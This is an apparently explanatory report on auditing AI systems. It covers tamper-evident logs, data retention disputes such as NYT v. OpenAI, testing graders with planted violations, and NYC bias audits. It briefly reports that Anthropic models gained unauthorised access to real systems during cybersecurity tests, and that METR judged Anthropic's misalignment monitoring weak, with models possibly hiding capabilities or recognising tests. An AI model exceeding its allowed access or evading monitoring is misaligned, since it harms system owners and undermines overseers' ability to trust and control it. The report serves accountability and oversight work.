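A cryptographic hash function turns data of any size into a fixed-length number that serves as a fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash. The same data always give the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

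h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function and h(i) is the hash stored with entry i. The first entry uses an agreed starting value in place of an earlier hash. Suppose the retailer's log has three entries about one application, and a manager later edits entry 2 to make a two-second review look careful. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Text after the edit | Recalculated hash |
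|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02, assistant gives application D a score of 55 | 7a1c | Unchanged | 7a1c |
| 2 | 09:20, recruiter opens D for 2 seconds | e05b | 09:20, recruiter opens D for 200 seconds | 93f0 |
| 3 | 09:24, rejection goes to D | 41d9 | Unchanged | c62e |

If the manager changes only the text, an auditor who recalculates the second hash gets 93f0, but the log still contains e05b. If the manager replaces e05b with 93f0, the third entry's stored hash, 41d9, no longer matches, because it depended on e05b. The manager can fix that by replacing 41d9 with c62e. The log is then consistent, and the auditor cannot detect the edit from the log alone.

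Anyone who had noted the original final hash, 41d9, would notice the change at once. A hash chain therefore lets an outsider detect tampering by keeping only one short number instead of a copy of the whole log, but it does not prevent tampering.

### Merkle trees

To check one old entry against the latest hash in a chain, an auditor has to recalculate every hash that follows it. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. The software hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until one hash, the root, covers the entire log.

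With eight entries, the retailer can show that entry 3 belongs to the log by supplying three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines it with these in order, and checks that the result matches the root. The proof needs one more hash each time the log doubles in length, so a log of a million entries (about 2²⁰) needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, measured a proof of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, for a log of 10,000 actions by AI agents.

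The retailer could use such a proof to show Ms Nowak's lawyer the entry for her rejection without revealing other applicants' entries. A similar proof shows that April's log begins with an unchanged copy of March's, so the retailer has only added entries.

### Signatures, timestamps and witnesses

A digital signature shows who vouched for a record. The retailer signs the root with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The retailer cannot easily deny having issued that root, but it could still rewrite the log and sign the new version.

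A trusted timestamp shows that a record existed at a certain time. For example, a retailer sends a hash of the record to a timestamping authority, which returns a signed statement of the hash and the time. The authority never sees the record. If the timestamp is from March, nobody made up the record in June after a complaint.

The retailer can also publish each day's root or send it to an outside witness, such as an auditor or a trade union. The established model is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. The logs are Merkle trees that accept only additions, and major browsers reject certificates that lack evidence of logging. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. The retailer, however, would have to keep applicants' records private and publish only the roots, which applicants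 are unlikely to monitor. Somebody therefore needs the explicit job of storing and comparing the roots.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes (2026)* points out that an operator's own append-only log can make tampering evident, but outsiders still have to trust the operator. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) consider a hash chain on write-once storage enough for internal audits. If two organisations have agreed on an auditor, a timestamping authority or a transparency log may be the cheapest and simplest choice. The paper recommends a public blockchain, a ledger that no single organisation controls, for disputes between parties that have not agreed on whom to trust.

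Their own recorder publishes a root on a blockchain after every 100 events, at a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. In tests on artificial workloads, it detected every edit, deletion, reordering and forked history, with no false alarms. It typically added a delay of 48 millionths of a second per event, so speed and cost are weak reasons to leave a log unprotected. How often the retailer publishes a root matters more. If it publishes at midnight, a manager can alter the morning's entries that afternoon undetected, because no witness yet holds a root that covers them.

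### False entries, missing entries and split logs

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) includes tamper-evident logs among its checks on human oversight, citing a professional auditing manual. The retailer could pass this check with a log full of false entries. If the assistant writes "recruiter reviewed application" when nobody did, the hash chain protects that entry from later changes but doesn't detect that it is false.

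A second record from a different source gives some protection. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives a hypothetical example in which a firm requires a person to use an authorisation server to approve each external email that has an attachment. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed an email in the chat window, and the mail gateway's log shows that it was sent, but the authorisation server has no record of an approval. Comparing the three logs reveals the violation, which checking the signature on the agent's log would not have done.

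Omissions are harder to find than alterations because an event that nobody recorded has no hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder does not guarantee completeness. Numbering the entries makes a later deletion visible, since the sequence would jump from, say, 4,017 to 4,019, but it cannot reveal an event that the software never numbered.

Comparing the log's total with the email server's can also miss such events, because one missing rejection and one invented rejection cancel out. The retailer should match individual messages, looking for emails without log entries and log entries without emails. This requires both systems to store the same case number.

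The comparison is more convincing if the assistant's provider cannot write to the email log, and even more so if the retailer cannot alter it either. An outside email company could keep the log, and rejected applicants have their own copies of the emails. Even then, no log would include a message sent by an unrecorded route.

The retailer could also keep two versions of the log, each with valid hashes and signatures, and show one to its auditor and the other to an applicant's lawyer. The auditor and the lawyer would discover this only by comparing the roots they had received for the same day. Zhang's system also needs this kind of outside comparison. It protects the log from the AI agents it records, but somebody with full control of the computer could stop the software, change the stored entries and rebuild the tree.

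### Which model produced the answer?

An applicant who complains about an answer from 12 March needs evidence about the model version that produced it. The version label in the log is not enough to identify it, because a model can change under the same name. Release dates are not enough either, because a provider may send requests under one product name to several models.

The provider can create better evidence before anything goes wrong. At release, it hashes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), instructions and settings. It signs the hashes, sends them to a witness and archives the files. With each answer, the software that runs the model records the hashes of the files it has loaded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends also identifying the agent's tools and approval controls, since changing these can change what the agent does even if the model stays the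 same.

After the complaint, an investigator hashes the archived files and compares the results with the log entry. She can also give the archived model the same question, vacancy record and settings. A long answer that matches the logged one word for word supports the log, but a different answer does not refute it, because language models often generate text partly at random.

A deployer that does not have the model's weights cannot hash them, but according to Dehghantanha and Homayoun it can save copies of its settings and any documents the model drew on. Someone outside both companies can save the conversation, the time and any version name the service displayed, but an unannounced update makes it impossible to reproduce the answer later. An investigator could ask the service the same 50 questions every day, and a sudden change in many of the answers would suggest a new version but would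 not show which one.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun list proving which model version ran as an open problem. A dishonest provider could run one model and log the hash of another. Some processors can sign a statement of what software they have loaded, which would make this harder, but the investigator would then have to trust the hardware and its manufacturer.

### Deleting data without breaking the log

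An applicant who asks about shifts may mention a pregnancy, a disability or a debt. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than their purpose needs and to keep it no longer than necessary. People can also demand deletion, with exceptions that include legal claims. But the AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, and an applicant may need the evidence later.

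If the hash chain includes the conversations, deleting one makes it impossible to recalculate that entry's hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by encrypting the content and storing it separately. The hash chain covers only a short record with the time, the type of event and a hash of the content, so the chain can still be verified after somebody deletes the content.

An ordinary hash can reveal personal data. If the log contains the hash of an applicant's date of birth, anybody can hash the roughly 25,000 dates in the past 70 years and see which one matches. A salted commitment prevents this. The software generates a long random number, the salt, and stores H(salt, data). Anybody who has the salt and the data can confirm that they match the log, but once the retailer deletes both, recovering the data by guessing is infeasible. While the salt exists, the retailer should treat the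 commitment as personal data too, because the retailer can still link it to a person.

Backups make deletion difficult because a conversation that the retailer erased in one place may survive on an old disk. If the retailer encrypts each conversation with a separate key, it can make every copy unreadable at once by deleting that key. Separate keys also let the retailer limit disclosure, for example by giving an auditor who is investigating three events out of a thousand only three keys.

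Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate these keys from a shared key for each batch of events, which saves storage. However, anyone who obtains the shared key, such as through a court order, can read the whole batch. Deleting one conversation's key also has no lasting effect while the shared key exists, because the software can recalculate the deleted key. A retailer that expects deletion requests should generate an independent random key for each conversation or applicant.

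The retailer can also replace names with random codes and have a separate team guard the list that matches codes to names. Or it can keep only summaries, such as the number of false answers each month, though every method removes some evidence.

| Method | What people can still show | What they can no longer show |
|---|---|---|
| Salted commitment, after deletion of the salt and the data | An entry existed at that time and nobody has replaced it | What the entry contained |
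| Encryption, after deletion of the key | The same, with unreadable copies remaining | What the conversation contained, even if it would have cleared the retailer |
| Separated identities, after deletion of the list | What happened in each coded case | Which case was Ms Nowak's, or how selection rates differed by sex if only the list recorded it |
| Aggregated summaries, after deletion of the answers | The published rate, if people trust whoever calculated it | Whether reviewers labelled the answers correctly, or the rate under a new definition |

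Replacing names with codes does little to protect people's identities in free text. An applicant who writes that she was the only woman driving a forklift at a named warehouse has identified herself without giving her name. Summaries can also expose people when they cover small groups, for example if a shop had just one applicant from a certain ethnic group.

The retailer might use a privacy rule as an excuse to destroy damaging records. To prevent this, it should set its deletion schedule in advance and log each deletion with the date and the rule that required it. For example, it could keep the full text of chats for six months and have an outside auditor recheck a sample of the labels before deleting the text. If someone complains, the retailer should suspend deletion of the records the complaint concerns. Lawyers call this a legal hold, and in a dispute over ChatGPT, a court applied one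 to nearly all records.

### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models, and other news organisations brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their journalism. OpenAI normally deletes a conversation within 30 days of a user's request, so potential evidence was disappearing.

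In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, magistrate judge Ona Wang refused in January 2025 to order OpenAI to keep all its output logs. She asked whether it could set aside the chats of users who had requested deletion, or anonymise them. OpenAI objected that this would conflict with users' wishes and with privacy laws, and by May it had not said whether it would preserve such data voluntarily. On 13 May, she ordered it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where users had requested deletion or privacy laws required it (Wang, 2025).

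In *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Lightcap (2025), called the order an overreach. It covered people who used ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and most companies that used OpenAI's models through its API. These people and companies had no part in the lawsuit, and those who pressed "delete" expected their data to be erased, but it was kept. OpenAI stored the data separately and let only a small legal and security team access it.

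OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, and Wang formally lifted the order on 9 October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. In an update that October, OpenAI wrote that it was still storing some user data from April to September 2025 because the Times continued to demand it, but that it had not given the data to anyone.

The news organisations obtained a different set of logs, a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. The law firm Anderson Kill says the sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes temporary chats, deleted chats and ChatGPT Enterprise accounts. It therefore contains no conversations from the period when the retention order was in force. OpenAI offered to search for relevant conversations and hand over only those, but Wang rejected this. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat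 logs in copyright litigation* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. OpenAI's proposal would have protected more users, but the news organisations would have had to trust its search.

Removing personal details caused another dispute. In a joint filing, the plaintiffs write that OpenAI first delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, or nearly 1,000 per conversation, and that Wang called it "unusable" (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January 2026. A critical commentary on the case, *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, makes the opposite complaint, that people can often trace supposedly anonymous data back to individuals. Both objections can be right, because the details that identify a user may also be needed to understand the conversation.

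In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs that predated its filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July, the plaintiffs asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They alleged that it had kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order and had replaced more than a million conversations in the sample, about 5%, because the originals were gone. They also alleged that it had compressed tens of billions of logs into an unsearchable form.

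If the deletions were unrelated to the conversations' content, replacing 5% of the sample would hardly affect an estimated rate. But users may be more likely to delete chats in which they got around a newspaper's paywall. At worst, if every missing conversation contained copied articles and no replacement did, the sample would understate the rate by about five percentage points, which would be a large error if the measured rate were 1%.

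These are one side's allegations. OpenAI replied in August that the news organisations were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI says it complied with the order to produce the 20 million logs. The court does not seem to have ruled on the penalties. As of 2 November, it had also not decided whether either side could win without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

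Labelling records by shop, vacancy, date and type of event can help the retailer keep a legal hold narrow. If a court ordered it to preserve the March rejections from New York shops, it could do so and keep deleting chats from everywhere else. The retailer should also find out what its suppliers keep. The retention order did not affect companies with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stored their prompts or answers. If the assistant's provider has such an agreement, a court order against OpenAI would not expose applicants' conversations, but the only records of what the assistant told them would be the provider's and the retailer's own logs.

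## Independent checking of records and monitors

The retail chain's claims can be wrong even if nobody has altered its log, because its staff choose which entries to count, label the chat answers and calculate the rates. A checker who only reads the finished report has to trust that they did this correctly. She learns more by redoing part of the work, which auditors call re-performance, and by testing whether the chain's monitors catch violations she already knows about.

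### Repeating the work

Suppose the chain reports that recruiters reviewed all 4,000 applications it rejected in March, that 3% of the sampled chat answers were false, and that the impact ratio for women was 0.73.

To check the reviews, the checker picks 60 rejections at random and traces each one to its sources: the email the applicant received, the application as it then stood, and the entry in the applicant-tracking software. She has to draw the sample herself after the month has closed, because otherwise the chain could prepare those 60 files in advance. If all 60 pass, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on the share of rejections without a review, so as many as 200 of the 4,000 might still lack one. The sample tests whether the log is trustworthy, but the claim about all 4,000 still depends on running the rule over every entry.

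An independent checker also has to look for cases missing from the log. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling files for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and developers' claims about their risks, and found a fourth incident in the missing set.

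Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. That is some reassurance, but finding all four is compatible with a search that catches only about half of such incidents (the 95% Wilson interval is 51% to 100%). Anthropic also knew about all four before it ran the wider search. In this case, preparing the files for an outside checker exposed the gap, so the checker was useful even before reading them.

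To check the 3%, the checker relabels some of the 400 sampled answers without seeing the first labels. If she reread only the 12 that reviewers marked false, she could lower the rate but not raise it. Suppose she agrees about those 12, rereads 100 of the 388 that passed, and finds two false ones. That suggests about eight among the 388, so the rate in the sample is nearer 5% than 3%. Because this estimate rests on only two cases, the interval is wide, from about 2 to 27 extra false answers.

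An auditor can recalculate the impact ratio in minutes, but she probably won't find an arithmetic error. The assistant shortlisted 120 of 400 men and 66 of 300 women. Suppose an analyst had removed 30 women who withdrew before the shortlist was ready, but kept the men who did the same. The women's selection rate would have risen from 22% to 24.4%, and the impact ratio from 0.73 to 0.81, even though every formula in the spreadsheet was correct. The auditor can discover this only if the records she receives include the rows the analyst removed.

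### Inserting known violations

A monitor's own records don't show what it missed. The checker can measure how much it misses by planting cases whose correct label she already knows. She writes 60 misleading answers about pay and shifts, which no applicant sees, and adds them to the transcripts that the chain's grader reads. She keeps a sealed list of them so that she can remove them before anyone calculates the monthly rate.

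Suppose the grader flags 48 of the 60. Its measured sensitivity is then 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 68% to 88%. If reviewers confirmed 40 misleading answers among the grader's flags in March, there were probably about 50 in total that month. The sensitivity interval implies a range of about 45 to 59, which doesn't account for chance variation in the 40 itself.

A grader that flagged everything would have found all 60, so she needs to plant acceptable answers too and count the false alarms. She can also check whether staff opened the flags on time. If the chain's policy gives them a week, and they opened only 36 of the 48 in that time, the monitoring as a whole caught 60% of the planted cases.

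Real violations may be harder to find than planted ones, because people who write test cases know the rule and tend to break it plainly. Planted answers may also sound unlike the assistant, so the grader could flag them for their style instead of the violation. If the provider tuned the grader on similar examples, the test will overstate the grader's accuracy even more. Splitting the results by difficulty shows how large the overstatement can be.

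| Planted cases | Number | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: the answer gives the wrong wage | 30 | 29 | 97% |
| Subtle: "up to $22 an hour" when new starters get $18 | 30 | 19 | 63% |
| All | 60 | 48 | 80% |

The overall 80% depends on the checker writing equal numbers of each kind. If three-quarters of real violations are subtle, the grader catches about 72% of real violations overall.

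An auditor who tests a grader with planted violations can make the test more realistic by changing one detail in genuine answers or by reusing violations found through complaints. It also helps if the person who writes the cases has never seen the grader's instructions. Planted cases can only cover kinds of failure that someone has thought of, so people still have to read a random sample of the answers the grader passed.

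### Who does the checking

An internal reviewer, a paid auditor and a public inspector could all run these checks, but they would have different levels of access and different incentives to be thorough.

| Checker | Access | Independence | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reviewer from another team | Usually the widest: raw logs, settings and colleagues | Weak, since managers can overrule or reassign the reviewer | Wants to prevent an embarrassing failure, but may not want to delay a product or criticise colleagues |
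| Paid external auditor | Whatever the contract allows, which may exclude the provider's model | A separate organisation, but the client chooses and pays it | Has a reputation to protect, but hopes for repeat business |
| Public authority | Wide if the law lets it demand records, narrow if it must wait for complaints | Independent of the company, though not of budgets and politics | Earns no fee from the company, but may avoid slow or costly cases |

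An auditor's incentives can distort what it reports. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) cites research on air quality that found false data from both regulated firms and their third-party auditors. In one of the cited studies, an experiment by Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors whom factories chose and paid tended to report pollution just below the legal limit. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully. The retail chain could copy part of this by letting a trade union pick the auditor from an agreed list and by fixing the fee before anyone knows the results.

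A company can also publish more than one review. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would act against people's intentions in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic released it with a review by its own staff and another by METR, so readers could compare them.

Before a high-risk system goes on sale under the EU's AI Act, Buscemi and colleagues explain, its provider either assesses it through an internal procedure or goes to a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated. The Act as adopted in 2024 assigns recruitment software to the internal procedure. The assistant's provider would therefore assess its own product, and an authority might look at it only after something had gone wrong.

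### Auditing against ethical principles

An auditor can also judge an organisation against principles instead of a specific claim. Mökander (2023), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, defines ethics-based auditing as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with predefined ethics principles. He argues that its promise depends on three ideas: regular and transparent procedures improve governance, identifying risks at the design stage can prevent harm, and operationally independent auditors judge more objectively.

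Most earlier work on the subject was theoretical. Mökander spent 12 months observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and went through such an audit with an outside auditor in 2021. He and Luciano Floridi reported that the main difficulties resembled familiar problems of corporate governance: getting decentralised units to apply the same standards, deciding what the audit should cover, managing internal communication and change, and measuring actual outcomes.

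Mökander concludes that ethics-based auditing has significant conceptual, technical and institutional limitations, but that a well-designed audit helps organisations identify and reduce some ethical risks. His evidence comes from a single company, which he discloses also funded his doctorate. Without a similar company that skipped the audit, it is hard to tell how much difference the audit made, so the study is better evidence of the limitations than of the benefits.

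He also warns that claiming a system "has been audited" may create false security and is hard to verify without a shared idea of what an audit involves. An auditor who confirmed that the retail chain had a fairness policy and a committee to discuss it could call this an ethics-based audit without examining any rankings.

Mökander and his co-authors propose auditing language models at three levels: the company that builds the model, the model itself, and each application that uses it. Findings at each level inform the audits at the others. This division suits the recruitment assistant because an auditor hired by the chain can test the chat but probably cannot inspect how the underlying model was trained.

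### Checks of documents and tests of behaviour

Buscemi and colleagues map the AI Act's requirements to activities an assessor can carry out. They divide 11 broad requirements into 48 narrower ones, from which they derive 66 verification activities. Of these, 53 are "controls", which concern governance, documents, procedures and safeguards, and 13 are "tests", which measure how a system behaves or performs under specified conditions.

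All seven activities for human oversight are controls, as are all those for accountability, quality management and record-keeping. An assessor could complete them all without measuring how often the recruitment assistant makes a mistake. Technical robustness has the most tests, with five of its seven activities. They include chaos engineering, in which engineers introduce faults in production-like conditions to see whether the system copes. A monitor can be tested in the same way, by planting known violations and checking whether it detects them.

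The labels do not reliably indicate how much an assessor will learn. The mapping labels red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, as a test. But the activity it describes is checking whether anyone conducts such attacks, which an assessor could do by reading a report. Several controls that are not labelled as tests could easily become tests.

| Activity in the mapping | Label | What an assessor could read | What an assessor could try |
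|---|---|---|---|
| Manual override | Control | The page of the manual on stopping a rejection | Ask a recruiter to stop one, and see whether the email still goes out |
| Support for assistive technology | Control | The provider's accessibility statement | Have a blind tester ask the chat about shifts using a screen reader |
| Ways to contest an outcome | Control | The appeals procedure | Appeal against a planted error and time the reply |
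| Fairness metrics for protected groups | Test | A table of impact ratios | Recalculate them from the raw decisions |
| Red teaming | Test | A report on last year's exercise | Try to make the chat state a false wage |

Buscemi and colleagues apply the mapping to a system for detecting cyberattacks inside vehicles, which they are studying with the manufacturer Scania. Some entries in their table describe work already done, such as testing the system with synthetic attacks. Others are instructions, such as to ensure there is a fallback mode, or plans for future versions. An auditor would have to separate these before using the table as evidence of compliance. The example also doesn't show whether two assessors using the mapping independently would reach the same verdict.

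### New York's published audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has been an informal test of published compliance evidence, with no comparison group. It requires bias audits by an auditor with no financial stake in the employer, and the published results must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The city keeps no central collection of the audits, so readers must search employers' websites for them.

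In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for employers' audit reports and notices as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice about the tool, including 11 that had posted both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (5%) had posted an audit report.

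The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its score or ranking, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. If the retail chain said that its recruiters gave the CV more weight than the assistant's score, an outsider could not easily disprove this.

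An employer without a visible audit may also use no such tool, may not have heard of the law or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have posted the audit where nobody can find it, or commissioned one and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that have shown their compliance but not those that are breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the figures could be different for shops and warehouses.

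In the audits that employers published, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the four-fifths line. Gerchick and colleagues later found that 53% of audits contained at least one low ratio, which is compatible with this because a single report can contain dozens of ratios. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below the line. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

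An employer might have a financial reason to withhold an audit that contains a low ratio. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty for not complying at $547,500 a year, and publishing a low ratio could help applicants bring a discrimination case that would cost the employer much more. Selective publication can make low ratios look much rarer than they are. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 50 of the audits contain a low ratio. If all the employers with good results publish but only five of the others do, 9% of the published audits will contain a low ratio.

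The law relied on complaints for enforcement, but applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know exists. In December 2025, an audit by the State Comptroller examined the responsible agency, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), an online compliance guide, the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential breaches, whereas the agency had found one. The audit applied re-performance to a regulator. The auditors did not confirm all 17 breaches, but even if only half were real, the agency had missed most of them.

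According to the Comptroller's press release, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Null compliance therefore hampered the regulator as well as the students. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the agency handled complaints inconsistently, kept incomplete documentation and did little proactive enforcement. The agency committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In January 2026, DLA Piper was advising employers to prepare for stricter enforcement, but no published figures seem to show whether enforcement has become stricter.

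### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A checker can agree with a company's conclusion and still find its evidence weak. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026, assesses dangers including catastrophe from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

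*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) presents a check for METR that the reviewers describe as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not trace transcripts to their source or plant test cases in the monitors.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement therefore gives little assurance about later models, because limited capability becomes a weaker reason for confidence as models improve.

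The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders cannot judge the examples, but METR's conclusion is still a good reason to discount the public account of the monitoring.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept all of their conclusions. Anthropic does not seem to have published a separate reply. It had already acknowledged in its own report that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than it believed.

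Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. SE Gyges (2026) responded in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff, and had only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. The October review is evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic in public, but a more distant reviewer might have been harsher.

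METR had much greater access for its next two publications, both from 5 November, but could share less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

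METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can see what kinds of evidence METR relied on but cannot repeat its analysis.

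## From measurements to a claim of compliance

By the end of March, the retail chain has an event log, graded chat answers, impact ratios, complaints and perhaps an auditor's report. Its managers want to use these records to claim that the recruitment assistant meets the chain's ethical requirements. No single record supports that claim, and readers given all of them would still have to work out how they fit together. An assurance argument makes the connections explicit by breaking the main claim into smaller ones and giving the evidence for each.

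### How an assurance argument works

Engineers first used such arguments for safety. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces them to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulators set goals. Developers and operators chose how to meet those goals and had to argue that they had done so.

In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) extended the method to goals such as fairness and explainability. They begin with a goal that names the system, the setting and the value, then add claims about the system or the project, and then evidence. They also ask for a warrant, the reason the evidence supports the claim. For example, someone who hears a knock can conclude that a friend is probably at the door if she expected the friend at that time. Her expectation is the warrant.

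Part of the chain's argument could look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Warrant | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter reviewed every application before its rejection | Event log, matched with the email server's records | A "review" entry means that somebody considered the application | Applications that were open for two seconds |
| The chat rarely misleads applicants | Graded answers, corrected for the grader's mistakes | Reviewers judge answers much as applicants would | Applicants who feel tricked by answers that reviewers passed |
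| The ranking gives men and women the same chance | Selection rates and impact ratios | The men and women who applied were about equally suitable | Interviews showing that one group was more suitable |

The warrants are the weakest part of this argument, and a report that lists only claims and evidence omits them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published framework for placing evidence directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument to connect the two.

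Burr and Leslie advise judging each piece of evidence against its claim, then all the evidence for that claim together, and then the whole argument. The March impact ratio of 0.73 is evidence against the third claim, and a perfect review log does not change that.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) offers a reusable template, called PRAISE, for arguing that the use of a system is ethically acceptable overall. The paper defines the use as acceptable if the people it affects could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system. An applicant could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the assistant if they carried all of its risks for someone else's profit, but not just because they were disappointed.

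The people building the argument first list each group's benefits, with their likelihood and size. They do the same for the risks of harm that remain after precautions, then list the ways the system limits people's control over their own lives. The three resulting tables are the basis for an argument about justice, which is about whether the whole distribution is equitable. Transparency supports every step, since nobody can check the tables without the information behind them.

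Porter and colleagues rule out some distributions of risk and benefit. No group may bear only risk, and people who bear risk for a minimal benefit must get more benefit or some compensation. They assume, provisionally, that a company should not deploy a system if it cannot avoid such a distribution. In the chain's hiring process, the provider earns fees, recruiters save time and many applicants get quicker replies. But applicants with career breaks, whose scores version 3.3 lowers without good reason, may get no benefit and a lower chance of an interview. The chain would have to correct the scoring before it could complete the argument, even if the assistant performed well on average.

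Representatives of the affected groups then discuss what is left with a team from several disciplines. They move back and forth between their judgements about the case, general principles, and technical, financial and legal facts, adjusting the plan until everyone can endorse it without an unpalatable compromise. Porter and colleagues want an independent person, such as an ethicist, to be present because the most powerful participants could otherwise dominate.

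The PRAISE template uses an imaginary robo-taxi service as its example. It leaves open how to measure psychological harm, limits on autonomy and several other entries in its tables. Habli and colleagues later made PRAISE the ethical part of a larger argument that also covers the safety of the model and of the system around it.

### Attaching a threshold to a claim

An argument that nobody updates can stay on file long after one of its claims has become false. Safety performance indicators are meant to reveal such false claims. They come from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that Underwriters Laboratories published in April 2020. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the 281-page standard concerns the quality of a company's safety argument and does not prescribe technology or tests.

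*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold that bears on a particular claim. If the measurement is on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to revise its argument. A number without a threshold does not qualify, since a camera that misses 1% of pedestrians may be good enough in a car with other sensors but far too unreliable in a car without them.

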